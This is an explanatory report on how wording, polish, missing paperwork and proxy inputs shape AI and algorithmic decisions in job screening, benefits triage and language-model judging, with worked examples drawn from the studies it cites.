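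Some of that technology has since been dropped or restricted. HireVue, a large American provider of video interviews, said in the same year that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned most systems that infer people's emotions at work from their faces or voices. A related California law passed in 2026 prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools that infer a person's emotional state, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026). The law targets the monitoring of employees, so it may not cover job interviews. A ban on inferring emotions also does not clearly cover a personality score that rises when there are books on the wall.

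Newer tools often have a language model assess what the applicant said. A bookshelf in the background can't affect that assessment, but the applicant's manner of speaking still can. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) compared confident interview answers with versions that had the same technical content but were hedged with phrases like "I think". A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated seven of the 11 confident answers as showing at least a basic understanding and rated the hedged versions significantly lower. Eleven answers are too few to tell how large the penalty is.

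### Who loses, and why the employer does not notice

If the preference that Xu and colleagues found still holds when the model can see a full résumé, people who write their own applications probably lose the most. Applicants who hedge may lose too. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* links hedging to culture, gender and professional background.

Pagan and colleagues emphasise applicants who can't afford the better AI models, but how well an applicant knows the tools may matter more than money. The two models that run on a laptop came last, but this is weak evidence about poorer applicants, because people without a subscription can use free chatbots and few are likely to install a language model on their own computer. GPT-4o-mini, one of the cheaper models in the study, wrote some of the best-liked letters when there was no CV.

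Some screeners penalize writing style deliberately. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a screening method for Japanese employers, has the model assess whether the writing is concise and whether the applicant has mixed written, spoken and honorific styles. The criteria come from published advice to jobseekers. They could be a fair test of skill for jobs that involve writing to customers, but for other jobs they would probably disadvantage people who learned Japanese as adults.

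An employer is unlikely to notice any of this in its hiring records. Suppose a screener picks 25 of 50 applicants, and because of presentation it chooses two weaker applicants over two stronger ones. The employer interviews the weaker two and turns them down, as happens in any round of hiring. It never meets the stronger two, so it has no evidence of their ability. Its records also don't show which writing tool each applicant used.

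The employer won't see the problem in the quality of its hires either, unless the swaps are so common that good applicants run short. To find the error, it would have to interview a random sample of the applicants the screener rejected, or run a paired test.

### What hiring law asks auditors to check

Hiring law concentrates on discrimination between groups. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Under the rules that the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) adopted, the auditor works out the share of applicants the tool selects in each category of sex and of race or ethnicity. The auditor then calculates

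impact ratio = (selection rate of the group) / (selection rate of the most selected group)

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. A candidate counted as selected if their score reached the median. GPT-4o selected 76.6% of Asian candidates, the highest rate for any racial group, and 59.3% of Native American candidates. The impact ratio for Native American candidates is 59.3 / 76.6, or 0.77, which is below the 0.8 that US regulators have long used as a warning sign of discrimination.

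The ratio can't detect a preference for polish that affects all groups equally. If a tool rejects everyone who sends an unpolished letter, and a third of each group sends one, every group's selection rate falls by a third and the impact ratios stay the same. If unpolished letters are more common in one racial group, the ratio will fall, but the audit won't show why. The categories also leave out disability and first language, which could easily affect how an application reads.

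Enforcement of even the required checks has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 audit in which state auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how it handled complaints and reviewed compliance. Hiring tools can also pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role, according to a Stanford study reported in Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026).

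In Illinois, by contrast, amendments in force since January 2026 prohibit discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice when they use AI for these decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Lawsuits may put more pressure on vendors. An employment lawyer quoted in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) says that courts are letting claims against vendors proceed, as in a case against the software company Workday, but that employers remain responsible for the outcome.

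Discrimination law offers little help to applicants rejected only for a plain writing style. The European Union's AI Act may help, because it classes hiring tools as high-risk and requires assessments of them. Pagan and colleagues argue that these assessments could test whether a screener favours text from particular writing tools, though they note that current guidance does not mention the issue.

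### The case for the screeners

An employer that stops using an AI screener will usually go back to human recruiters, who also respond to polish. It would be unfair to reject the software for a fault that may be worse in recruiters. The studies of presentation in this section can't show which is worse, because none of them gave recruiters the same paired test as the models.

Research on older hiring software favours its use. *Decision Traces* cites a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which relying on an algorithm instead of managers' discretion improved the quality of hires. It also cites work by Cowgill from the same year as evidence that algorithmic screening can reduce bias compared with human judgment. These systems were not language models reading prose, so the results are stronger evidence for automated screening in general than for today's products.

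Giving recruiters better evidence about applicants may also reduce the influence of the résumé. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes two field experiments on a recruitment platform where an AI interviewed applicants and wrote a report for recruiters. Applicants shortlisted with the help of these reports were 17.5 to 20 percentage points more likely to pass a final interview with a person than those shortlisted from résumés alone. The final interviewers did not know how an applicant had reached the shortlist.

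The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 8.5 and 11.8 points, and two of the researchers work for a company that sells AI interviews. Some of the gain might also come from presentation, since a confident speaker could impress both the AI and the final interviewer. Still, the reports improved predictions most for junior applicants, whose résumés contain the least information, as one would expect if the interviews were adding real evidence.

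A model built for hiring may do better than a general one. Anzenberg and colleagues, who work for the hiring-software company Eightfold, compared the company's model with nine language models. Eightfold's model would score a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one about 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best language models. Its lowest impact ratio for race was 0.96, and no language model did better than 0.81.

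But "successful" here meant that the candidate had reached an on-site interview, an offer or a job. If the people making those decisions favoured polish, a model could score well by favouring it too. All the models received résumés that software had sorted into standard sections for skills, experience and education. That should weaken the effect of layout, though much of the applicant's wording remained.

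The strongest point in the screeners' favour is that the letters mattered little once a model could see the CV. In Pagan and colleagues' study, the job, the scoring model and its rating of the CV alone explained 90.6% of the variation in scores for the CV and letter together. Adding the identity of the letter's writer raised this to 91.1%. Even a small effect can change who makes a shortlist, as the displaced candidates show, but most candidates kept their places.

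A recruiter who dislikes plain writing affects only the applicants they see, but a popular model could apply the same bias at thousands of companies. Different models may also share a bias. When Pagan and colleagues' scorers ranked eleven letters for the same candidate without a CV, the average correlation between two scorers' rankings was 0.63. With the CV, it fell to 0.27, so an applicant whose letter scored poorly with one employer's model would have a better chance with the next.

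## Testing benefits triage

Benefits agencies use software to decide whose message staff should read first, whom to offer help and whom to investigate. There is little evidence on how presentation affects these decisions, because few agencies let outsiders run their models and the agencies' own reports rarely cover wording or spelling. Journalists probably came closest to a paired test of a benefits system in real use when they tested a welfare-fraud score from Rotterdam. For most other systems, evaluators have to reason from official descriptions and experiments on similar tasks.

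### Missing paperwork

People often lose Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, without anyone finding that they no longer qualify. States kept people enrolled throughout the pandemic and began checking everyone's eligibility again in April 2023. *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes* (Tolbert and Corallo, 2024) counts over 56 million renewals and over 25 million removals. It classifies 69% of the removals, or about 17 million, as procedural, which means, according to KFF's *Medicaid Enrollment and Unwinding Tracker*, that the person did not complete the renewal process. KFF, the health-policy research group that published both, adds that the percentage depends on how it is calculated.

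A procedural removal doesn't show that the person still qualified. Some people had probably found a job with health insurance and ignored the letter, while others may have moved or misread the form. The renewal records don't distinguish between these groups, because the states closed the cases without determining whether the person was eligible.

The amount of paperwork a state demanded probably mattered too. North Carolina made at least 90% of its renewals automatically, from data it already held, and removed fewer than 20% of the people it reviewed. Texas made at most 11% of its renewals automatically and removed more than half of the people it reviewed. The comparison is only suggestive, since North Carolina also widened eligibility during the period.

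A new Medicaid work requirement will soon add to the paperwork. Many adults aged 19 to 64 will have to show 80 hours a month of work, community service or a similar activity, unless they are exempt or earn enough to satisfy the requirement. States must start checking this by 1 January 2027 under *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), a rule from CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid. In November 2026, CMS let states choose a transition period until 30 June 2027. States that choose it must still check people, but they will not deny or end anyone's coverage solely for failing to meet the requirement.

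States have until 11 December 2026 to decide whether to take an optional six-month delay in enforcing Medicaid work requirements, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). By late November about a dozen had said they would take the delay, while Iowa planned to enforce the rule from 1 December. States will also have to recheck people's eligibility twice a year instead of once. In *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026), KFF expects the delay to temporarily protect many people who would have lost coverage because they couldn't navigate the rules.

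Nebraska started its Medicaid work requirement early, in May 2026, and CBS News' *It's the paperwork, not the work, causing enrollees to lose Medicaid* attributes the coverage losses there to paperwork. Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) describes a cancer patient who received notice that his coverage had ended. It also cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the policy will leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034. Before it offered the delay, CMS projected that 2.3 million fewer people would be on Medicaid in fiscal 2027, according to Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule on Medicaid Work Requirements*. Both figures include people who don't meet the requirement as well as people who meet it but can't prove it.

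Suppose a state trained a model on its renewal records to predict who still needs Medicaid, labeling people who kept their coverage "need" and people who lost it "no need". At the national rates, 1,000 records would divide as follows.

| Outcome | People | What the state found out | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed automatically | 421 | Eligible | Need |
| Renewed after the person responded | 269 | Eligible | Need |
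| Removed as ineligible | 96 | Not eligible | No need |
| Removed for procedural reasons | 214 | Nothing conclusive | No need |

More than two-thirds of the "no need" labels would belong to people whose eligibility the state never determined. If half of those 214 people still qualified, about a third of all "no need" labels would be wrong. Everyone who didn't return a requested form would be labeled "no need", so the model would learn that a missing form means no need, as it would from the rent fund's unreturned follow-up forms.

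The effect would be weaker if the file used the same blank for people who ignored a form and people who never received one because the state renewed them automatically. Then 66% of the people with a blank would be labeled "need", compared with 74% of those who returned a form.

The claim that a model would treat a missing form this way is an inference from how models learn, not a finding about any state's software. A missing form might be weak evidence of lower need if people with other insurance are the least likely to reply. But the labels exaggerate that evidence by counting every missing form as proof of lower need.

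Changes in how benefits are administered can quickly distort such records. ABC News reports that the number of people receiving food assistance in Arizona fell by about half between June 2025 and August 2026, and that state officials blamed their own difficulties in applying new rules. A model trained on Arizona's 2026 records would probably count much of the drop caused by these difficulties as a fall in need.

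An evaluator with access to a benefits model can test whether it penalises incomplete forms, using complete files from people whose need a caseworker has confirmed. The evaluator blanks one field at a time, choosing facts the agency already holds elsewhere, such as a date of birth, and runs the file through the model again. If approvals fall, the model is penalising applicants for leaving out information the agency already has.

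### Recorded fluency in Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Its developers trained it on 12,707 past investigations, according to a magazine article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The model consisted of 500 small decision trees, each using up to nine questions about a person. It combined the trees' results into a score between 0 and 1, and the city typically investigated the 1,000 or so people with the highest scores.

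About 20 of the model's 315 inputs concerned language, such as which language the person spoke, how well they spoke Dutch and whether they had passed the language test that Dutch law requires of many recipients. Other inputs recorded caseworkers' impressions, including comments on people's physical appearance. None of the inputs included text written by recipients, but a person's manner could still influence the score through what an official had typed into the file.

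Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model, its code and, through a mistake by the city, its training data. The reporters ran two copies of the data through the model, one with everyone's Dutch recorded as poor and one with it recorded as strong, and left the other inputs unchanged. People were about 2.22 times as likely to be in the high-risk group when their Dutch was recorded as poor. In the same kind of test, recording everyone as a woman instead of a man made them 1.25 times as likely to be in that group.

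Because nothing else changed, this is strong evidence that recorded fluency itself raised the score. The reporters repeated the test on artificial data designed to resemble the real records and found an even larger gap. Some of the altered files may have described very rare kinds of people, such as a lifelong Dutch speaker with poor Dutch. The exact ratio could also differ among the city's actual recipients. The reporters tested only the version of the model the city used in 2020 and 2021.

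Missing comments also affected scores. Caseworkers were less likely to have filled in fields such as "attitude" for people with weak Dutch, and leaving those comments out of the reporters' profile of a young migrant worker raised his score slightly. Many files also contained a language code of 0 that the city could not explain, and people with that code were more common in the high-risk group than among recipients overall.

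The reconstruction can't show whether people with poor Dutch broke the rules more often, because the city withheld the outcomes of the investigations. If they did, it may have been by accident. The label "yes fraud" covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating, so it could apply to someone who misunderstood a letter and reported a change of income late. A model can predict that label correctly and still send investigators to honest people who struggle with paperwork.

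The predictions were poor in any case. The city's evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. A random sample of investigations had found violations in about 21% of cases, so a 50% improvement would mean that about 32 of every 100 people investigated had a violation and the other 68 did not.

Lighthouse Reports and WIRED investigated the score and concluded that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Rotterdam accepted the general findings and agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background. The city also noted that some residents born in the Netherlands have low literacy. An audit by ethnicity alone would miss the harm to them.

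According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam's code included a bias check that the city never ran. The check covered gender, age, district and relationship status, but it would not have tested the language inputs directly. The city says that other internal assessments did find bias, and that it changed the inputs four times before it suspended the model.

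### Two British tools that read claimants' words

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses two tools that read what claimants write and flag people who may need urgent help. Neither tool decides whether someone receives a benefit, so a mistake caused by spelling or handwriting would usually delay help rather than lead to a refusal. A delay can still seriously harm someone who is at risk of suicide or about to lose their home.

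The simpler tool checks messages that people send through their online accounts for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, a public record from October 2025, says that it handles around 2 million messages a month. It searches each message for certain words and phrases, multiplies each match by a weight and converts the total into a probability that the message is urgent:

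P(urgent) = sigmoid(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Each x is 1 if the message contains a particular phrase and 0 if it doesn't, each w is that phrase's weight, and b is the starting value. Suppose b is −4, "evicted" has a weight of 3 and "tonight" has a weight of 2. A message containing both words gets a total of 1 and a probability of 0.73. If the writer types "evikted" and the search doesn't recognise it, the total falls to −2 and the probability to 0.12. With a cutoff of 0.5, the tool would flag the first message but not the second.

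These weights are invented, and DWP's searches may allow for common misspellings. But the department lists non-standard spelling as a risk, and its developers removed very rare words and phrases from the training data, which would tend to remove unusual misspellings. Short messages may also be at a disadvantage because they contain fewer phrases that could match. But missing commas are unlikely to matter, since the developers removed punctuation, and a tool that only counts phrases can't score a message higher for elegant sentences.

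The tool learned from 53,635 messages that specialist staff had flagged as urgent and about 5.4 million that they had not. In 2024, about 15 of every 100 messages it flagged were urgent (a precision of 15.3%), and it flagged about 80 of every 100 urgent messages (a recall of 79.7%). DWP expects low precision because urgent messages are rare, and 85 false alarms may be acceptable if the tool also finds 15 people in danger.

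The recall figure may be too high. The specialist staff had flagged only messages that contained certain key words, so the training data could label an urgent message as non-urgent if the writer had used different words. Suppose 1,000 urgent messages arrive and 800 of them contain a key word. If the tool finds 79.7% of those 800 but only 30% of the other 200, it finds about 698, and its true recall is about 70%. DWP doesn't explain in the record how it identified the messages that the tool missed in 2024, so nobody outside the department can tell whether the recall figure is too high for this reason.

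People who describe a crisis in a second language are probably among the most likely to use different words. Case managers still read every message and can add or remove a flag. That protects people from being ignored, but the tool exists because case managers can't read everything at once. The tool replaced a manual process that took more than 24 hours.

The other tool scans paper letters. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a record from November 2025, describes a service that reads about 25,000 documents a day. Software turns each scanned page, including any handwriting, into text, then removes personal details. The language model BART checks the text for eight kinds of vulnerability, such as financial hardship or domestic abuse. If it finds none, a second step sorts the letter by subject, such as a change of address.

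To make this judgement, the scanner turns each theme into a statement, for example that the writer is in financial hardship, and BART estimates how likely the letter is to support it. BART's developers trained it to decide whether one statement follows from another. It has not learned from past DWP decisions, so the scanner has no direct way to pick up caseworkers' preferences from old labels. BART could still favour polished letters because of its original training, and poor handwriting could be misread before the letter reaches BART. DWP says the handwriting conversion is highly precise but gives no error rate.

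The published testing is limited. The developers used at least 15 invented letters per theme, some publicly available examples and two real letters with personal details removed. They report that the model made no mistakes on the test data, but they used the same material to adjust its settings. Even if the 15 letters on a theme had been a fair sample, a perfect result would be consistent with missing up to 18% of real letters on that theme. The record lists precision and recall as measures but gives no figure for either.

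An analytics team checks the model's daily list of flagged letters before passing it on, and letters that aren't on the list go through the department's ordinary process. After launch, staff reviewed the model's results daily and adjusted its thresholds, which improved precision. But a higher threshold usually makes the model miss more people, and reviewers who see only the flagged letters can't notice those it missed.

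According to the record, the model's input contains no protected characteristics or proxies for them. This seems unlikely for letters from the public. Even with the name removed, a letter's grammar and spelling can suggest that the writer learned English as an adult or has a learning disability.

DWP carried out equality assessments for both tools, but the records do not show how well either one handles short, misspelled or non-native messages. To test the message tool, the department could start with a few hundred messages that staff have confirmed as urgent. It could misspell one word in ten, or ask people who learned English as adults to express the same facts in their own words, and then count how many messages the tool still flags. The tool uses a fixed formula, so it should give the same result each time it processes the same message. To test the letter scanner, several people could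 copy out the same letter by hand, and comparing their copies with a typed version would show whether the handwriting or the wording causes the errors.

### Experiments on wording and format

General-purpose language models can respond to cues about who is writing. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether such cues affect answers about benefits. They took 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people who had reported their gender, age and ethnicity. After each conversation, they added a question about whether the user qualified for a US benefit and included all the relevant facts. Two open-weight models, Llama3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion), answered yes or no.

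The final question was worded the same for everyone, so the earlier conversation should have made no difference. But both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they were eligible than to tell men. Kearney and colleagues tested five subjects, including medicine and law, and in some cases a model's answers differed significantly between women and men, or between Black and White users, on more than half of the questions. On benefits, Qwen3 was much more sensitive to the user's group than Llama3.

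These counts make the effects look larger than they are. With thousands of conversations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, and about 5% of questions would pass the test by chance. The average effects on the yes-or-no questions were mostly no larger than about 0.1 in log odds, enough to move a 50% chance of hearing "yes" to about 52.5%. That could matter across millions of enquiries, or for cases close to a cutoff, but most people would get the same answer.

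The title implies a stronger conclusion about language than the experiment supports. The conversations differed in subject as well as style, and some users may have stated their gender or ethnicity outright. The researchers did not check which cues the models used. The experiment is therefore good evidence that irrelevant earlier text can influence an answer about benefits, but weak evidence that dialect or polished writing is responsible. It also did not compare the models with humans.

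Kearney and colleagues cite earlier studies that changed the dialect directly. In one, models recommended harsher sentences for defendants whose tweets were in African American English than for those whose tweets were in standard American English. In another, dialect made no significant difference to which places to live or universities the models recommended. Neither study concerned benefits, so an agency would still have to run its own paired test.

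Medicine offers a closer comparison with people, because clinicians also use short written accounts to decide who needs attention. For *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) created 800 medical cases from 200 originals. To test style, they had an AI rewrite patients' questions to sound unsure, with words such as "maybe", or more expressive, with words such as "wow". To test format, they had an AI turn case descriptions into doctor-patient conversations or summaries of those conversations.

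Four language models and 36 medical students then answered three questions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed resources such as a test or a specialist. Three students judged each case, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The models were much more cautious than the students. They almost always recommended further resources and almost never told patients to manage at home. The students recommended managing at home far more often, with an average gap of about 37%.

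Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that style affected the models more than it affected the students. They base this on mutual information, which measures how well a decision on the original case predicts the decision on the rewritten one. Mutual information was significantly higher for the students on nearly every question and type of rewriting.

Mutual information is a poor measure for models that almost always give the same answer. Suppose a model answers "no" to managing at home in 99 of 100 cases, and rewriting never changes its answer. The mutual information between its original and post-rewrite answers is only 0.08 bits, because its answers barely vary. Suppose students answer "yes" in half of the cases, and rewriting changes ten of their 100 answers, five in each direction. Their mutual information is 0.53 bits. The students would appear far more stable than the model, even though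 they changed ten answers and it changed none.

The human result has a flaw with the opposite effect. Different students judged the different versions, and they agreed with each other only moderately. This disagreement should have lowered their mutual information, so style may affect any one student less than the result suggests. A better test would measure a flip rate for each model and for students who judged both versions some weeks apart, with a noise floor for each. For now, the finding that models are more sensitive to style is plausible but not firmly established.

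The pattern was reversed for format, where the students changed their recommendations about 20% more than the models did. With summaries, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often and further resources about 20% less often. Some of the difference between students and models must come from comparing different students, and models that nearly always give one answer have little room to change. The summaries may also have left out medical details, in which case the students were right to change their recommendations.

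If a caseworker reads only an AI summary of a claim, the summary could change the decision even if the model doesn't decide the claim. An agency that uses summaries should give some caseworkers the original claim and others the summary. It should then check whether the two groups' decisions differ more than those of two groups who both read the original.

Tests of uncertain language can be hard to interpret, because "I think I have chest pain" may express real doubt or may just be how a nervous person speaks. For a benefits claim, the tester should add hedges only to facts that the claimant can't reasonably doubt. "I think my hearing is on Tuesday" might justify checking the date, but "I think I have two children" should not change anybody's score.

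### Finding need without an application

An agency can avoid scoring people on how well they fill in a form by not asking for one. For Medicaid, CMS urges states to use data they already hold before asking people for documents. Of the people who kept their coverage after 2023, 61% were renewed automatically. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, offers a similar idea for rent assistance.

The county's rental assistance has gone to tenants who knew to ask for it. A tenant facing eviction could phone a helpline or get a referral, pass an initial check and join a waiting list. The county worked through the list in order, and a social worker then asked for documents to support the claim. Some tenants lost their homes before they reached the front of the list. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024)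 reports that in a typical monthly group, about 75 people facing eviction became homeless within a year, and about 50 of them had never applied for assistance. Even a perfectly neutral model for scoring applications would have missed those 50 people.

Vajiac and colleagues worked with the county on a model that covers everyone with a recent eviction case, whether or not they have asked for help. It uses about 7,000 features from county and state records, including earlier evictions, stays in shelters and visits for physical or mental health care. Each month it selects the 100 people most likely to use homelessness services in the next 12 months, which is about as many as the county can help. The researchers trained each version on past data and tested it on what happened afterwards.

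| Way of choosing 100 people | Of those chosen, how many became homeless | Share of all who became homeless |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | 20 | 22% |
| Most recent use of homelessness services | 15 | 17% |
| Longest wait since a court allowed the eviction | 3 | 3% |
| At random | 2 | 2% |

The model would also have found 28% of the people who became homeless without having applied, or about 14 of the 50. Much of this gain doesn't require machine learning. Ranking people by how recently they used homelessness services would have found 23% (11 or 12 people). A county could explain that rule to the public in one sentence and apply it without collecting 7,000 features.

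The comparison with the present system is less certain. Vajiac and colleagues could not rerun the real waiting list, so they used the time since a court had allowed the eviction instead. That leaves out who phones, who keeps their place and who can find the right documents. The people at highest risk may also need more than a payment of back rent to stay housed, so predicting homelessness accurately may not be enough to prevent it. The researchers tested the model on new data without acting on its predictions, and planned a randomised trial to see whether the payments would keep these tenants housed.

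The approach requires the county to examine sensitive records about people who never asked for help. A tenant might accept a call about rent but object to officials using a visit to a psychiatrist to decide whom to call. An agency could use such data to look for fraud, as Rotterdam did. Vajiac and colleagues were consulting affected residents before the trial, and they want social workers to keep control of the decisions. A county could also reduce the intrusion on privacy by leaving out the health records if tests show that the model does nearly as well without them.

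Existing records also have gaps. Someone who has often used county services has a long file, while a recent arrival or a person who avoids officials has a short one. The model may wrongly rate a person with a short file as low risk, much as another model might wrongly rate a person who left a form blank as low need. Nebraska's work requirement could have a similar problem. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the state has a nearly 300-page index of diagnosis and procedure codes to help identify people with medical conditions. The state can't use those codes to identify a sick person who hasn't seen a doctor recently.

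Allegheny's label has the same weakness, because it counts people as homeless only if they use homelessness services. A tenant who loses a flat and sleeps on friends' sofas for a year would appear in the data as still housed. The reported accuracy doesn't reflect this mistake, because the researchers checked the predictions against the same records. People whose landlord forced them out without going to court would not be on the list. The county would still need a helpline for them, and a way to help callers who can't produce the documents.

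## Testing language models used as judges

AI developers use language-model judges on a large scale to compare their systems, so most tests of these judges use chatbot answers or computer programs instead of applications for jobs or benefits. These tests are good evidence that a judge can respond to presentation, but poor evidence of how much a particular organisation's judge will.

### What the prompt asks for

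With the simplest prompt, the judge gives each answer a single score, such as a rating from 1 to 10. Suppose answer A deserves 6 for content and 9 for form, and answer B deserves 8 for content and 5 for form. A judge that weights content and form equally gives A 7.5 and B 6.5. Someone who sees only those scores could easily conclude that A is more accurate.

A pairwise prompt, which asks for the better of two answers, magnifies small differences in form. Yagubyan found that when two judges scored competing answers separately, the answers' scores differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Neither difference was significant, yet both judges picked winners when they compared the answers side by side. Allowing ties doesn't fully solve this. Tripathi and colleagues found that judges often picked a winner between answers of matched quality instead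 of declaring a tie.

A rubric prompt lists the criteria for the judge to apply. Presentation should have little effect on the verdict for "gives the correct total", but "explains clearly" explicitly rewards it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* used three prompt formats: one criterion per prompt, all the criteria with a verdict on each, and all the criteria with only an overall score, such as 3/5. The last format doesn't show an auditor which criteria the judge thought the answer had met.

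### Two early warnings

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and language models compare AI-written answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. The paper first appeared in July 2023, so the language models it tested are several generations old.

Wu and Aji proposed using a separate Elo rating for each quality. Elo ratings estimate a competitor's strength from its wins and losses. Rating the qualities separately significantly improved the language models' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but not the crowd workers'.

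In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) built SOS-Bench, a large collection of tests for AI systems, and found that judges' preferences did not correlate with measured safety, world knowledge or instruction-following. They also report that judges prioritized style over factuality and safety. These judges, too, predate the models of 2026.

The missing correlation alone does not prove that style was responsible, since judges might have rewarded another quality that the tests did not measure. Later studies address this by changing the presentation directly.

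### A preference for headings and lists

The clearest example is the preference for markdown that Soumik measured in *Judging the Judges*, using 50 pairs of answers with the same content and showing each pair in both orders. The measure is

style bias = share of verdicts for markdown − share of verdicts for plain prose

The score runs from −1 to 1, and ties count for neither side. A score of 0.76 with no ties would mean that the judge chose markdown 88% of the time. Soumik measured length bias the same way, using pairs in which one answer had extra elaboration but no new facts.

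| Judge | Style bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

The preference for markdown depended heavily on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose it every time for mathematics and reasoning, but for creative writing Claude showed no preference and GPT-4o tended to choose plain prose. Each of these figures comes from only 20 verdicts. Soumik notes that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read, in which case part of the preference is reasonable. The human annotators' much weaker preference for markdown is evidence against this, but there were only two annotators, one of whom was Soumik, and they agreed on just 53% of the pairs.

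Soumik's position test may understate how much judges favour answers in one position, because it used two identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. The bias it measured never exceeded 0.04, which is why Soumik calls style the dominant bias. Order mattered more on ordinary pairs of answers. When Soumik ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdict changed, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ties rose from 3% to 14%. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) also used ordinary pairs, with 21 judges. The most affected judge, Qwen 3 8B, chose the answer in its favoured position about 69% of the time.

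### Which corrections helped

Soumik compared nine strategies, including the uncorrected prompt, a rubric, step-by-step reasoning, a vote among several models, and running each comparison in both orders.

The most successful strategy on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, was to combine reasoning, a rubric and judging the answers in both orders. It raised agreement with the human raters from 58% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 3.3 70B also improved, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o hardly changed.

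Better agreement did not mean less style bias. Under the combined strategy, Gemini 2.5 Pro's style bias was still 0.74, and Claude's rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step reasoning alone lowered style bias more effectively, to 0.60 for Gemini and 0.49 for Claude, but those are still strong preferences.

LLMBar is a more relevant test of whether judges favor polish, because it pairs a clearly better answer with one that is superficially attractive. Reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on it from 74% to 87% but had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the gains for the other three judges were small enough to be chance. Showing each pair in both orders and counting every disagreement as a tie lowered all five judges' accuracy, by 11 points for GPT-4o, since a tie is always wrong when one answer is better.

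### Conflicting evidence on length

On Soumik's padded pairs, three of the five judges preferred the longer answer. All five could recognise completeness, since each chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time in 25 other pairs where the shorter answer had lost real content.

Norman and colleagues report almost no effect of length, even though their 21 judges included all five of Soumik's, along with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for every judge. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was 0.001, compared with a length bias of 0.44 in Soumik's test. They suggest that length no longer needs to be a leading concern with standard pairwise prompts, but warn that they tried only one prompt.

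One reason to prefer Soumik's result is that the answers in MT-Bench differ in quality as well as length. The correlations are also suspiciously small, since chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative, with 2,391 pairs. A real length preference could have cancelled out if the calculation reversed the verdicts but not the length differences when combining the two answer orders. Soumik's sample is small, at 50 pairs, and a single AI model wrote the padding, but it tests length much more directly.

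Judges can still prefer certain wording when texts are of equal length. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small models choose between human and AI summaries of about 100 words, showing each pair in both orders. The judges rarely chose the human summary, and most favoured the AI one more strongly when it shared fewer phrases with the human one. No human readers compared the summaries, so the AI versions may have been better. Still, the result fits the preference for AI-written résumé summaries that Xu and colleagues found.

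### Judges of research ideas

Some research groups use language models as judges to decide which AI-generated ideas to test in experiments. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, for example by adding confidence or a grand vision. Others removed the supporting substance, introduced a logical flaw or added real content.

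Six judges scored each version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. Ji and colleagues' style index is the average size of the difference between a restyled version's score and a plain paraphrase's score. The other two measures are how often the stronger idea scores higher in general, and how often it does so when the weaker idea has the more persuasive style. These are the results for the four general-purpose judges when they saw only the idea.

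| Judge | Style index | Stronger idea scored higher | Stronger plain idea beat weaker polished one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.78 | 86% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.49 | 76% | 75% |
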